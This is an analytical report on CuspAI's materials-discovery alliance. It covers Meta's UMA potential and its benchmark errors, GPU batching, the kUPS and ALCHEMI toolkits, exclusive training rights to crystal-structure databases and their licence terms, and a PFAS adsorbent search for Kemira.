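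| Test | Small model, version 1.2 | Medium model, version 1.1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, energy per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Alloys of many metals, energy per atom | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
| Unfamiliar catalysts, binding energy | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar molecules, total energy | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Molecular crystals, energy per atom | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| Unfamiliar MOFs, gas binding energy | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

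UMA meets or nearly meets most of the targets, but its error for MOFs is three times the target. This is a serious weakness for carbon capture, because gas uptake depends exponentially on binding energy. At room temperature, an error of 100 meV changes the predicted equilibrium constant for binding by a factor of about 50, and an error of 300 meV changes it by a factor of about 100,000. UMA still did slightly better than the previous best model, which had an error of 316 meV, so the problem affects the whole field.

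According to *UMA models*, a set of online course notes, the ODAC23 dataset of MOFs covers only two gases, carbon dioxide and water, and contains few empty frameworks. A Foundry member looking for a framework to hold a hydrocarbon, or one with an unusual structure, should therefore check UMA's results against DFT before relying on them.

### Where potentials fail

A model's average error on fixed structures doesn't show how it behaves during a long simulation. If one bad prediction pushes two atoms too close together, the next forces can be enormous and the simulation may fail. *UniFFBench* (2025) tests general-purpose potentials, including UMA, against experimental measurements. The time per step differed between models by no more than a factor of four, but when *UniFFBench* accounted for simulations that never finished, practical efficiency differed by a factor of more than 53. For a company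 choosing a potential, the failure rate could therefore matter more than the advertised speed.

UMA also directly models interactions only between atoms within 6 ångströms of each other. Information can travel further by passing from atom to atom, but not across an empty gap. If a molecule starts 7 ångströms from a catalyst's surface, the model therefore calculates no force between them, although real electric forces reach much further. UMA learns each electric charge and spin state separately, so it may also do poorly on values missing from its training data.

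The Decoder reported that Meta had named polymers, certain metals and molecules with complex arrangements of extra protons as open challenges. Version 1.2 added polymer data. The original small model had a more basic fault. It did not reliably predict that two identical crystals placed far apart have twice the energy of one, a property called extensivity. Meta has archived that model and directs users to later versions.

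Comparing a potential with experiments is difficult when the experiments disagree. Under pressure, zinc sulfide changes from one crystal structure to another. Published room-temperature measurements of the transition pressure range from 12 to 25 gigapascals, as Unglert and colleagues noted in November 2026. A potential could be wrong by several gigapascals and still fall within that range. The researchers know of no published measurements of the compound's melting point under pressure, so nobody can yet check the melting line they calculated.

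Even a model that reproduced DFT perfectly would repeat DFT's errors, and predicting properties that depend on the electrons, such as bandgaps, would still require a separate model.

### Meta's licence

Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download UMA for free, and companies may use it commercially. Applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. Users may modify the model and own their modifications, but if they pass on UMA or a modified version, they must use the same licence. Researchers who publish results must acknowledge UMA.

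Meta bars the use of UMA for military or nuclear purposes, weapons development and illegal drugs. It also bars work that risks injuring people in connection with operating critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. That probably doesn't prevent Goodyear from designing a new rubber, though the terms don't define exactly which work is barred. Meta doesn't offer UMA in China, Russia, Belarus or countries under comprehensive sanctions, which could affect a multinational member with laboratories there.

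These conditions mean that UMA is only loosely "open source", because the usual definition of open-source software does not allow restrictions on field of use. Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, nevertheless used the term for FAIR's models in the launch announcement. Two alternatives to UMA, MACE and Orb, have fewer conditions in the versions that CuspAI distributes.

### Running many simulations at once

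A faster chip may not speed up a small simulation. An Nvidia H100 can perform thousands of operations in parallel, but simulating a crystal of 32 atoms involves too little computation to keep it busy. In a standard set-up that Unglert and colleagues examined, the chip was active only about 16% of the time. Most of the remaining time went to preparing each calculation and sending instructions to the chip.

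*Batching* reduces this waste by combining many separate crystals in one calculation. The steps of a single simulation must run in order, because each starts where the last one ended, but a program can compute the next step for 64 different crystals at once. The researchers' own program took 0.62 milliseconds per structure even without batching, because it compiles the whole step into efficient machine code. Batching 64 structures cut this to 0.14 milliseconds.

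The table applies their timings to the batch of 1,000 candidates with 100 steps each. The DFT row again assumes one hour per candidate.

| Method | Time per structure and step | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| DFT on one machine | – | 1,000 hours |
| Potential on one processor core | 52 ms | 87 minutes |
| Potential on 16 processor cores | 4.5 ms | 7.5 minutes |
| Potential on one H100, one structure at a time | 5.2 ms | 9 minutes |
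| Potential on one H100, 64 structures at a time | 0.14 ms | 14 seconds |
| Potential on four H100s, 256 structures at a time | 0.035 ms | 3.5 seconds |

Replacing DFT saves the most time, even on an ordinary processor. An H100 that handles one structure at a time is no faster than 16 processor cores, so the chip is worthwhile only with suitable software. Batches of more than about 64 structures fully occupied a single H100, and further speed required more chips.

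These savings make new kinds of calculation possible. The Vienna researchers needed about ten billion energy calculations to map the solid and liquid forms of zinc sulfide at different temperatures and pressures. Their final simulation took six days on four H100s. At 5.2 milliseconds each, the same number of calculations would have taken more than a year and a half.

### kUPS

CuspAI's simulation toolkit, kUPS, applies the same principle. CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations* describes the toolkit's ready-made programs, which cover three tasks. Two of these are relaxing crystals and running molecular dynamics at constant energy, temperature or pressure. The programs for both accept UMA, MACE or Orb as the potential.

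The third program estimates how much gas a porous material would hold. It repeatedly tries to insert, remove, shift or rotate a gas molecule inside the pores, and accepts or rejects each change based on how it affects the energy and on the pressure of the gas outside. The predicted uptake is the average number of molecules in the pores over many attempts. The program uses a traditional formula for the forces between molecules instead of UMA. This avoids UMA's large errors for MOFs, but the formula has errors of its own, and the program treats the gas molecules as rigid.

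In the *Handbook* for kUPS, CuspAI says the toolkit can run thousands of independent systems on one chip. It stores the atoms of all the systems in shared tables and labels each atom with the system it belongs to. One compiled function then advances every system together. But the program must reserve its memory in advance, so if atoms crowd together and the list of neighbours outgrows its space, kUPS has to enlarge the list and run the step again.

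This design suits the screening stage of a Foundry project, where thousands of small candidates need the same test. It helps less with a single very large simulation, such as a realistic model of the boundary between a battery's electrode and its electrolyte. That depends more on splitting one system across several chips, which Meta's UMA software is designed to do.

### ALCHEMI

Nvidia announced ALCHEMI, its AI Lab for Chemistry and Materials Innovation, in 2024. It is a set of software with three layers. The lowest, Toolkit-Ops, contains basic operations that nearly every simulation needs. The Toolkit above it combines these operations into programs that relax structures or simulate how atoms move over time. The top layer provides cloud services for researchers who want results without building their own software. Nvidia aims the two lower layers at developers, including start-ups, so those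 layers are the natural match for CuspAI.

Listing each atom's neighbours is one of the basic operations. The simple method measures the distance between every pair of atoms, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 atoms. A faster method divides space into small boxes and compares each atom only with those in its own box and the boxes next to it. Nvidia provides both methods and can run them on many structures at once. Earlier tools often did this work on the CPU while the more expensive GPU sat idle.

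Toolkit-Ops also calculates two forces that potentials tend to miss when they consider only nearby atoms. One is electric attraction and repulsion over long distances. The other is dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms that helps hold gas molecules in pores. Standard DFT doesn't account for dispersion systematically, so Nvidia supplies a common correction called DFT-D3. Nvidia's version considers atoms only in pairs, which generally makes the attraction somewhat too strong. Adding these terms to a potential that has already learned part of the attraction would count that part twice.

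The reported speed gains depend heavily on the job. Orbital, which develops the Orb models, sped up its calculations by about 1.7 times for large systems and 33 times for batches of small ones. Matlantis, a Japanese simulation service, ran some operations up to ten times faster. Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy*, published in June 2026, said Lila Sciences had screened materials 50 times faster with Nvidia's relaxation service. For VASP, a widely used DFT program, Nvidia reported a threefold gain from running several calculations on one chip. All these figures come from Nvidia and its partners. Judging by them, DFT is harder to accelerate than the potentials that replace it.

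Nvidia supplies similar tools to companies with ambitions close to CuspAI's, such as Lila Sciences. Lila is building its own AI platform and autonomous laboratory for materials, and it isn't a founding member of the Foundry. Anyone can download the Toolkit and Toolkit-Ops for free.

### What the two companies promised

Nvidia, whose venture arm has invested in CuspAI, made the more concrete commitment. The launch announcement, as reproduced by North American Clean Energy, says that Nvidia "will provide the compute infrastructure". It gives no number of chips, hours of use, value or end date. It also doesn't say whether Nvidia is donating the computing, discounting it or selling it at the normal price, or whether members can use it directly or only through CuspAI. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, spoke of combining its infrastructure with chemistry expertise but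 added no details.

The amount of computing Nvidia contributes matters because CuspAI says a discovery system has to screen billions of candidates. At the best single-chip speed in the Vienna tests, one H100 would take about 162 days to relax one billion small crystals in 100 steps each. A cluster of 162 chips could do it in a day, which a company that has raised more than $650 million could easily afford. If one candidate in a thousand then needed an hour of DFT, the follow-up would take a million machine-hours. Nvidia's contribution would be most valuable for this second stage and for long simulations at realistic temperatures, though a modest allocation would help little with either.

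Meta's commitment is harder to identify. According to the announcement, FAIR develops UMA and the Foundry "will leverage" it, but Meta had already released the model to everyone. Meta's *Pretrained models* also promises regular updates to all users who accept the licence. A company outside the Foundry can therefore download the model and use it for the same commercial work.

Membership could still bring benefits that the licence doesn't, such as early access to new versions of UMA or a version trained on members' laboratory results. Help from FAIR's researchers would also be valuable, especially in adapting UMA to MOFs, because the standard terms don't require Meta to provide support. The launch announcement mentions none of these benefits. CuspAI and Meta do have a working relationship to build on. Fergus called them longstanding partners, and Taco Cohen, Welling's collaborator on equivariant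 networks, is one of UMA's authors. CuspAI lists Meta and Nvidia as the Foundry's two "core partners", separately from its industrial members.

### What CuspAI has delivered

The first public version of CuspAI's toolkit, *kUPS* (2026), supported UMA and MACE in April, three months before the Foundry launched. CuspAI also distributes a converted copy of UMA's small model, version 1.2, under Meta's licence and with its trained parameters unchanged. The copy includes five of the original's seven DFT settings and omits the two newest, for oxide catalysts and electrolyte boundaries. Members can therefore test this part of the Foundry themselves, but CuspAI has not disclosed how often MIRA uses UMA in their projects.

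The connection with ALCHEMI is less certain. At the launch, CuspAI said it had built kUPS in collaboration with Nvidia's ALCHEMI team and that kUPS "is integrating" with ALCHEMI, which implies that the integration was unfinished. Nvidia had by then extended Toolkit-Ops to JAX, the programming framework kUPS is built on, which removed one technical obstacle. Integration would probably add speed more than new abilities, because kUPS already has its own methods for finding neighbours and calculating long-range electric forces.

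CuspAI released version 1.0.8 of kUPS in October 2026. The public description of that version, *kUPS* (Gao, Köhler and colleagues, 2026), lists UMA and MACE among its features but does not mention ALCHEMI. The integration may exist in code that CuspAI keeps private, or in a part of the toolkit that the short description leaves out.

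## Crystal-structure databases and exclusive rights to train on them

Anyone can download Meta's UMA and Nvidia's toolkits, so these tools alone do not set CuspAI apart from its rivals. In the launch announcement, reproduced by North American Clean Energy, CuspAI argues that training data determine the quality of a materials AI "almost entirely". It says it has secured exclusive rights to train AI on the field's main experimental records, naming the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

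### What an entry contains

Most entries come from shining X-rays at a crystal. The atoms scatter the rays into a pattern of spots, and a crystallographer works out which arrangement of atoms would produce that pattern. According to KAUST, a Saudi university that provides the CSD to its researchers, an entry consists of the crystal's symmetry, the dimensions of its unit cell and the coordinates of the atoms in it.

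The entry for table salt takes a few lines. The unit cell is a cube with edges of 5.64 ångströms. One sodium atom sits at a corner, (0, 0, 0), and one chlorine atom sits halfway along an edge, (½, 0, 0). The symmetry rules generate the other six atoms in the cell. Multiplying the coordinates by the edge length gives distances, so neighbouring sodium and chlorine atoms are ½ × 5.64 = 2.82 ångströms apart. A metal-organic framework can need hundreds of coordinates, but its entry has the same form.

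Coordinates alone do not always show which atoms bond to each other. *Accessibility vs Sustainability* (Bruno, 2011), a talk on behalf of the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), described how the centre's editors assign bonds, charges and hydrogen positions. They also correct errors in the file, match the structure to its publication, and add a chemical diagram and a name. In one example from the talk, ultraviolet light had turned a molecule trapped in a crystal into two differently shaped forms, in proportions of about 63% and 37%. The two forms overlapped in the deposited file, and an editor separated them using the discussion in the paper.

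The CSD holds over 1.4 million structures, according to CCDC's *New Structures Added to the Cambridge Structural Database*. The ICSD, which covers salts, oxides, alloys and other inorganic crystals, has more than 290,000 structures dating back to 1913, according to E-MRS's *FIZ Karlsruhe*.

### How structures reach the databases

CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe, which runs the ICSD, rely on other scientists to measure the crystals. More than half a million authors from over 110 countries have contributed to the CSD since 1965, according to CSA Trust's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cambridge Structural Database* (2026). Scientists usually deposit a structure when they publish a paper about it. The two organisations have run a free joint deposition service since 2018, according to CCDC's *CSD Data Partnerships*. Under CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use*, they hold each file in trust until publication,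 then make it freely available and add the structure to the matching database.

Scientists can also send a structure to the CSD without writing a paper. IUCr's *CSD Communications* estimates that this makes public about 5,000 structures a year that might otherwise have gone unpublished. CCDC's *Trustees’ report and financial statements for the year ending 31st December 2024* (2024) reports over 6,000 for that year, more than a tenth of all additions.

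CCDC checks entries with software, some of it based on machine learning, and with its own chemists. By the end of 2024 it had retracted 1,002 structures because of doubts about the data or the publication, 264 of them that year. That is less than 0.1% of the database, so bad entries of this kind would probably do little harm to a model even if CCDC had missed another thousand.

FIZ Karlsruhe has hosted the ICSD since 1980, according to its *40 years of ICSD* (2025). For the past ten years, a partner, Technicum Scientific Publishing, has helped it add theoretical structures to the measured ones, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *A reason to celebrate* (2026). FIZ Karlsruhe's *Neues ICSD Scientific Manual 2025* (2025) puts growth at over 16,000 entries a year, including theoretical ones. CuspAI describes the ICSD as an experimental record, but that is true of only part of it.

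### What measured structures teach a model

The experimental records contain only materials that someone has made. A computed crystal may be impossible to make, even if DFT calculations predict that it is stable. A generator trained on measured crystals can learn which combinations of atoms tend to survive in a laboratory, although the data do not include the reasons.

Measured distances are also free of DFT's errors. PBE, the functional behind UMA's inorganic training data, usually predicts solids to be about 1% too large in each direction. Most DFT databases also describe perfect crystals at absolute zero, whereas X-ray experiments record real crystals at the temperature of the measurement, sometimes with solvent in the pores or two elements sharing a site. Such imperfections can determine whether a material works, but many generators require one definite atom at each position, so these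 entries need extra preparation before they can be used.

Measured structures are of little use on their own for predicting forces. A database entry shows where the atoms settled, but not the energy of that arrangement or the forces on the atoms if they were displaced. UMA learned energies and forces from DFT calculations, about 300 for every structure in the CSD and ICSD combined. CuspAI's pairing of the two kinds of data makes sense in principle, but the company has not published a comparison of MIRA with and without the databases, so nobody outside it knows how much they help.

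### What the databases leave out

Chemists deposit their successes in crystal-structure databases, but not their failures. Suppose they have published 50 crystals from each of two families of compounds, after 60 attempts with the first family and 1,000 with the second. The success rates are 83% and 5%, but a model trained only on the published crystals cannot learn from them which family is easier to make. It also cannot learn whether a missing compound is one that chemists tried and failed to make or one that nobody tried.

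Most properties are missing too, including a material's price, its lifetime in sunlight and the temperature at which it forms a film. CCDC is filling in some of the gaps. In 2024 it added details such as oxidation states and biological activity to more than 222,000 entries, and semiconductor-related properties to 35,000 structures, less than 3% of the database.

The collection includes few materials without a repeating pattern, such as glasses and the amorphous films in many electronic devices. Even among crystals, it reflects what chemists chose to study and could grow well enough to measure.

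### Wiley's scientific literature

Journal articles can supply some of what the databases lack. A paper may give the recipe, the yield and several measured properties, and language models can now extract these in bulk. But authors describe the same procedure in different ways and rarely publish their failures. Models also cannot recover details that a paper omits, such as the cooling rate.

CuspAI has licensed materials-science content from Wiley and other publishers it does not name. In a statement on CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution*, Armughan Rafat, Wiley's chief AI and data analytics officer, described the publisher's peer-reviewed literature as a foundational layer for future breakthroughs. Neither CuspAI nor Wiley calls this access exclusive.

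Other researchers can also use Wiley's articles with AI on some terms. The University of Fribourg's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* allows the university's users to put licensed Wiley and Elsevier articles into tools that do not learn from them. Users may also develop their own AI tools with these articles if the tools run in a secure environment the users control. CuspAI's advantage from the literature probably depends more on how well it extracts the information than on access to it.

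### CuspAI's claim and the data holders' statements

CuspAI has not published the contracts behind its "exclusive AI training rights", or said how much it pays, how long the rights last or whom they exclude.

The data holders describe the arrangement more modestly. In its notice of 21 July 2026, the day after the launch, FIZ Karlsruhe called itself the partner that provides the data and called the ICSD one of CuspAI's key sources, but did not mention exclusivity. Andreas Schwartz, its chief executive, said on CuspAI's site that he was proud to deliver a solid data foundation for AI. CuspAI gives his title as chief executive of the ICSD, but FIZ Karlsruhe's *Legal Notices* list him as head of the whole institute.

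CCDC's only public account of the deal appears to be a statement on the same site by its executive director, Suzanna Ward. She wrote that CCDC was "pleased to be a data partner" and that the initiative could catalyse the discovery of new materials. She did not mention exclusive rights or AI training either.

None of this contradicts CuspAI's claim of exclusivity, but CuspAI is the only source for it. A data holder might not mention exclusivity because its other customers would dislike it, or because the contract is confidential.

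### What ordinary licensees may do with AI

CCDC's standard contract gives some indirect evidence. Clause 3.2 of its *Licence Terms* bars subscribers from using CSD data with an AI system unless CCDC agrees in writing. The ban covers uploading the data, training or fine-tuning a model on them, building an index that a chatbot can search, and letting an outside AI tool process them through a plug-in or agent. It also covers offering clients a service that applies AI to the data. MIRA would be such a service if it used the CSD, so CuspAI would need a special agreement under these terms even if it had no exclusive rights.

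CCDC defines an AI system as any software that processes content using machine learning "or similar techniques". The ban therefore covers a small model that a student trains on a laptop as well as a commercial chatbot.

Clause 3.3 makes an exception for transient use within the subscriber's own organisation. The AI system may keep the data only as long as it needs them to produce an answer, plus a reasonable period afterwards. Only authorised users may have access, and nobody may use the data to improve the system. If another company runs the system, that company must be bound by contract not to train on the data, and must offer business-grade confidentiality and security. The result must not compete with CCDC's own products.

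Under this exception, a chemist could give one CSD entry to a company's secure chatbot and ask why a bond is unusually long. Loading 10,000 entries into a permanent search index for the same chatbot would need a separate licence, and so would training a model to predict bond lengths.

However, clause 3.3 does not permit *embeddings*, which CCDC defines as mathematical representations of the data, "whether stored transiently or persistently". A language model turns every input into such representations to process it, so the clause, read literally, would forbid the use it has just allowed. CCDC presumably means stored indexes, but a cautious university lawyer might hesitate to approve that use, especially because clause 3.4 makes subscribers cover any losses CCDC suffers from a breach.

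These are standard terms, and CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreements* warns that individual agreements may differ.

### How the licence changed

CCDC used to allow much more. Its *Licence and Support Agreement* (2015) with the University of California San Diego does not mention AI. It lets the university use the data for any scientific research, and develop software for its own use that includes the data or knowledge derived from them. In *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?* (2025), CCDC still told subscribers with a full paid licence that they could train algorithms and models on the data.

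| Use of CSD data | 2015 licence | Guidance of March 2025 | Current standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model for internal use | AI not mentioned; software for own use allowed | Allowed with a full paid licence | Separate written agreement |
| Share the trained model outside | Separate signed agreement | Ask CCDC first | Separate written agreement |
| Put a few entries into an AI tool | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed under the conditions for transient use |
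| Build an index for an AI tool to search | AI not mentioned; software for own use allowed | Not mentioned | Separate written agreement |
| Publish original data | Written agreement | External sharing not allowed | Up to 100 entries in a research paper; more with written consent |

The current terms are undated, but the 2025 guidance suggests that CCDC introduced the AI restrictions after March of that year. CuspAI has not said when it signed its deal, so the deal may have prompted the change, or the new terms may have come first and obliged CuspAI to negotiate.

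CCDC also had a reason unrelated to CuspAI for its conditions on AI systems. In its summary of the terms, it says they are there to prevent leaks and the "erosion of the CCDC data's value". A model trained on the whole CSD could answer many of the questions that scientists now pay for a subscription to answer.

### How far the exclusivity could reach

In English copyright law, an exclusive licence normally excludes everyone except the licensee, even the owner. CuspAI's rights can hardly be that broad, because CCDC would then have to stop its own machine-learning work or obtain an exception. CCDC uses machine learning to check its entries, and its research in 2024 included an AI tool that ranks *co-formers*, compounds that might crystallise together with a drug.

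The rights could instead apply to a single field, such as materials other than medicines. That would suit CCDC, since most of its industrial subscribers are pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies that would resent losing the right to train their own models. The exclusivity could also apply only to commercial firms or large generative models, or last for a fixed number of years. These are all guesses. Exclusivity limited to commercial materials design would block CuspAI's direct rivals but leave universities free to negotiate, while a ban on all other training would affect the whole of structural chemistry.

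CCDC's standard terms point towards a narrower deal. They still refer subscribers to a separate licence for training models, which would be pointless if CCDC could no longer grant one. However, the terms may be a template that CCDC wrote without CuspAI in mind.

The other is the Innovation Fund, which CCDC (2026) launched in August at a crystallography congress in Calgary. It offers up to £300,000 in total to start-ups and university spin-outs anywhere in the world that build on structural chemistry data, particularly with AI and machine learning. Successful applicants may receive access to the CSD and help from CCDC's scientists. CCDC has not said that this access includes training rights. Its invitation to AI companies suggests that it may, but CCDC wants ventures in areas that complement its own work, and a company could meet that description with software that uses CSD entries only temporarily.

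Exclusivity also cannot undo earlier training. Subscribers on older contracts could build models for their own use. Because CCDC normally introduces new terms when a subscription is renewed, some could have kept training for months after the terms changed.

### Arguments for and against such deals

CCDC, the charity that curates the database, earned £9.9 million in 2024, 91% of it from subscriptions, and spent £10.8 million, mostly on staff. Investment gains reduced the loss to about £445,000. CCDC blamed slow revenue growth on fewer new subscribers and a high rate of cancellations, and cut its workforce from 112 to 101. The database grew by roughly 50,000 structures that year, so total spending came to a little over £200 per new structure, although the money also paid for software, research and training.

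Universities could not easily make up the difference. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, agreed to pay £98,437.50 before tax for a licence that gives participating British academic institutions access from January 2026 to March 2027 (UKRI, 2026). Annualised, that is less than 1% of CCDC's revenue. A well-funded AI company could pay far more, which would help keep it free for everyone to deposit structures and view individual ones.

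The objection to exclusive training rights is that CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe are selling data other people produced. Scientists grew and measured the crystals, often with public money, and gave the results away. Most deposited their data long before anyone thought of training a generative model on it, so they cannot have agreed to give one company an advantage.

Payment and exclusivity are separate questions. Suppose CCDC could sell five ordinary training licences for £1 million each, or one exclusive licence for £5 million. Either would pay for the same amount of curation, but the exclusive licence would prevent four other groups from training on the data. The extra price of exclusivity is what the buyer pays to keep them out, which is hard to reconcile with a charity's purpose of advancing chemistry for the public benefit. The best defence would be that no other buyers existed, or that CCDC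 has kept the exclusion narrow. Outsiders cannot judge either point without seeing the contract.

### The 2011 dispute over open crystal data

Scientists argued about who should control these data well before the rise of generative AI. In April 2005 the organisers of the Crystallography Open Database (COD), a free collection, wrote to CCDC and the International Union of Crystallography to say they could not accept that the Protein Data Bank had found funding for free access while the CSD and ICSD had not. Bruno answered for CCDC in 2011 that it received no public funding to create the CSD, whereas about 16 agencies supported the protein database.

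The dispute grew sharper in 2011, when Peter Murray-Rust, a chemist at Cambridge, wrote on his blog that scientists had produced the raw files and that CCDC controlled them, releasing less than 0.1% for free and the rest by subscription. CCDC replied that anyone could get any individual file for free and that it only prevented people from downloading the whole collection. It also said that, to its knowledge, no academic had ever gone without access to the CSD because of a genuine lack of funds.

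That year, the developers of COSMOS, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of small molecules from known structures, also objected that even academics could not use the CSD without severe restrictions. CCDC allowed them to put the program online, but users could submit only 100 molecules at a time and could not use it for commercial gain. The dispute was already close to today's question, because it concerned who may offer others a predictive tool built from the database as well as who may read it.

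Bruno considered a fully open model in which software would collect the files and work out the chemistry, volunteers would correct mistakes, and funding agencies or consultancy work would cover the costs. He doubted that it would capture every structure and feared that it would push the work back onto scientists. CCDC chose to make individual files easier to obtain and to keep charging for the curated collection. At that time, Bruno said that subscribers could use the data without restriction within their own sites, but the new AI clauses now limit that use.

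### Open alternatives

Bruno described two open collections as they were in November 2011. COD gathered crystal files, corrected their syntax and had recently begun to assign chemistry to the structures. CrystalEye assigned the chemistry automatically and charted the distribution of bond lengths. Both offered only basic searching. Anyone who trains a model on an open collection avoids CCDC's terms but has to do more of the cleaning that CCDC's editors do.

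CCDC gives away part of the CSD. It places no restrictions on a small teaching set, and it offers its collection of metal-organic frameworks free for non-commercial research under a Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate licence for the frameworks, which matter most here because carbon capture is one of CuspAI's main interests.

The free service for the CSD and ICSD bars systematic downloading and access by automated programs, so people may not use it to copy either database one file at a time.

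The Materials Project, founded by CuspAI adviser Kristin Persson, provides a large free database of DFT results for inorganic crystals. Many of its structures began as ICSD entries that researchers then relaxed by computer, so a model trained on them learns indirectly from the ICSD and also picks up DFT's errors. MatterGen was trained on computed structures like these, and any CuspAI rival can train on them too.

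## Kemira's search for water-treatment materials

CuspAI's launch announcement gave figures for only one completed customer project, which was for Kemira, a Finnish company that sells chemicals for treating water and making paper and board. According to the announcement, which North American Clean Energy reproduced, CuspAI screened 300 trillion possible structures and delivered twenty candidates in six months, a process that had previously taken Kemira years.

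The materials were meant to target PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that pollute drinking water. The announcement omits this, but Kemira and CuspAI had already disclosed it in a joint release on 21 May 2026, which gives the same figures. Kemira's *Annual Report 2025* also lists PFAS removal as the partnership's first project.

### Why PFAS are hard to remove

A typical PFAS molecule has a chain of carbon atoms covered in fluorine, with a negatively charged group at one end. The carbon–fluorine bonds are too strong for microbes or sunlight to break easily, and the charged end keeps the molecule dissolved. Kemira's water business mainly sells coagulants and polymers, according to its *January-June 2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026). Coagulants make dirt particles clump together and sink, but they remove little dissolved PFAS.

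The concentrations are also tiny. The US limit for PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, is four parts per trillion, or four nanograms per litre. If a litre of water at that limit also contains two milligrams of natural organic matter from soil and leaves, the organic matter weighs 500,000 times as much as the PFOS, and much of it sticks to the same surfaces.

Waterworks mostly rely on activated carbon to remove PFAS. This form of charcoal has so many tiny pores that one gram has roughly 1,000 square metres of surface. The fluorinated chains in PFAS repel water, so they settle on the carbon. Once the surface fills up, PFAS start to pass through the filter, and the operator has to replace the carbon or send it to a furnace for reactivation. Kemira is investing in a reactivation plant in Helsingborg, Sweden. In Kemira's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Antti Salminen called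 it the first in the Nordic countries and said Kemira also needed more specific technologies for PFAS.

The project covered three PFAS: PFOS, PFBS and GenX. Manufacturers introduced PFBS and GenX as replacements. PFOS has eight fluorinated carbon atoms, PFBS has four, and GenX has a short chain interrupted by an oxygen atom. Carbon generally holds shorter chains less tightly, so PFBS and GenX escape from a carbon filter sooner. Ion-exchange resins are positively charged plastic beads that attract the charged end of the molecule and often catch short chains better than carbon does. They cost more, though, and many waterworks use them only once.

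At very low concentrations, the amount *q* that one gram of adsorbent can hold is roughly proportional to the concentration *c* in the water:

*q* = *Kc*.

One gram can therefore clean about *q*/*c* = *K* litres before it is full. If *K* is 100 litres per gram, a waterworks that supplies 10 million litres a day would use up 100 kilograms of adsorbent daily. A material with a *K* of 1,000 would cut this to 10 kilograms, so the operator could pay up to ten times as much per kilogram, or more if the new material is easier to reuse.

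CuspAI looked for such a material among metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), because chemists can adjust the size of their pores and the chemical groups that line them. A narrow pore with a positive charge could in principle hold PFAS while keeping out larger organic molecules. But many MOFs fall apart in water, and some contain toxic metals. Kemira therefore asked for materials that are stable in water, environmentally acceptable, affordable and possible to make.

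Kemira's brief also called for removal at concentrations below one part per billion, a threshold 250 times the US limit for PFOS. The May release doesn't specify whether this figure applies to water entering or leaving the filter. It is a reasonable specification for water entering the filter, but if it applies to water leaving it, a material could meet the brief and still leave more PFOS in the water than the limit allows.

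### How long the project took

Kemira and CuspAI announced their partnership on 9 July 2025. According to Business Weekly's *CuspAI and Kemira join forces in AI-driven materials innovation* (2025), the partners said they expected AI to shorten discovery from as much as a decade to as little as six months, the same figure they later reported as a result.

Salminen told investors that the joint project started in June 2025. Six months from then would have been December, but the companies did not announce the results until late May 2026. They may have spent the extra time checking the designs or preparing patent applications, or they may have counted the six months from a later date. Neither company has published the dates.

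By the end, CuspAI had delivered more than 5,000 designs with predicted properties for all three PFAS, and the partners had selected about 20 for further work. They also reported finding new *functional groups*, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour. Kemira has not named these groups, but it might use them in other adsorbents even if none of the shortlisted materials works. The search for magnetic MOFs that Osama described also identified molecular features that can guide later searches.

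### What it means to screen 300 trillion structures

Checking 300 trillion structures one after another, at one millisecond each, would take about 9,500 years. CuspAI could have shortened this with parallel computing. About 19,000 processors, which a large cloud provider could supply, would finish in six months.

However, a millisecond is only enough for a crude test. In the Vienna researchers' timings, relaxing a 32-atom crystal took at least 14 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100. At that speed, CuspAI would have needed about 266,000 of these chips for six months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, they would have cost $2.3 billion, while CuspAI had raised a little over $200 million by May 2026. MOFs also tend to have far more than 32 atoms per unit cell, and calculating how strongly one binds PFAS in water takes much longer than relaxing it.

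Filtering by building blocks needs much less computing. Suppose chemists can build MOFs from 1,000 metal clusters and 10,000 organic linkers, arranged in 3,000 possible networks, with 10,000 ways of adding functional groups to the linkers. These 24,000 parts can form 300 trillion combinations. If a chemist rejects 900 of the clusters because they break down in water, that eliminates 270 trillion structures. Keeping the best tenth of each type of part would leave 30 billion combinations, which one processor could check in just under a year at a millisecond each. But some properties, such as whether PFOS fits in a pore, depend on the combination, so the filter can throw out parts that would have worked well together.

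A generative model can instead sample the space without examining most of it, and a small sample can be enough. If one structure in a million were good, 300 trillion structures would include 300 million good ones, and 3 million random picks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A well-trained generator should do better than random picks. But sampling cannot show that the final twenty are the best materials available, and the size of the space is almost no guide to how good the search was.

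The companies' descriptions fit sampling best. The May release calls the 300 trillion a "design space" and says CuspAI generated new structures from scratch, whereas earlier projects used AI to screen materials. The number looks like an estimate of how many MOFs are possible. CORC, a carbon-capture research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, gives a similar estimate of over 100 trillion, of which chemists have made just over 80,000.

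The only count of structures with full property data is the 5,000 designs, or one in 60 billion of the structures in the space. CuspAI probably generated and discarded many more. According to the launch announcement, MIRA can predict properties for "millions of candidates", but even a billion would be only one in 300,000 of the space. The May release claims the project evaluated a record number of structures but doesn't give the number. CuspAI may also have filtered building blocks or run crude tests on a huge scale, but neither company has described doing so.

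### Whether anyone has tested the candidates

The launch announcement refers to "validated novel candidates for further testing and validation". Validation usually means testing by experiment, but some researchers also use the word for checking a fast prediction against a slower, more accurate calculation. The table compares this wording with other descriptions of the project.

| Date | Source | The search | The shortlist |
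|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2026 | Kemira and CuspAI, joint release | "Explored a design space" | About 20 "priority candidates" |
| 17 July 2026 | Kemira, half-year report | No number of structures | New materials "advancing to a development and testing phase" |
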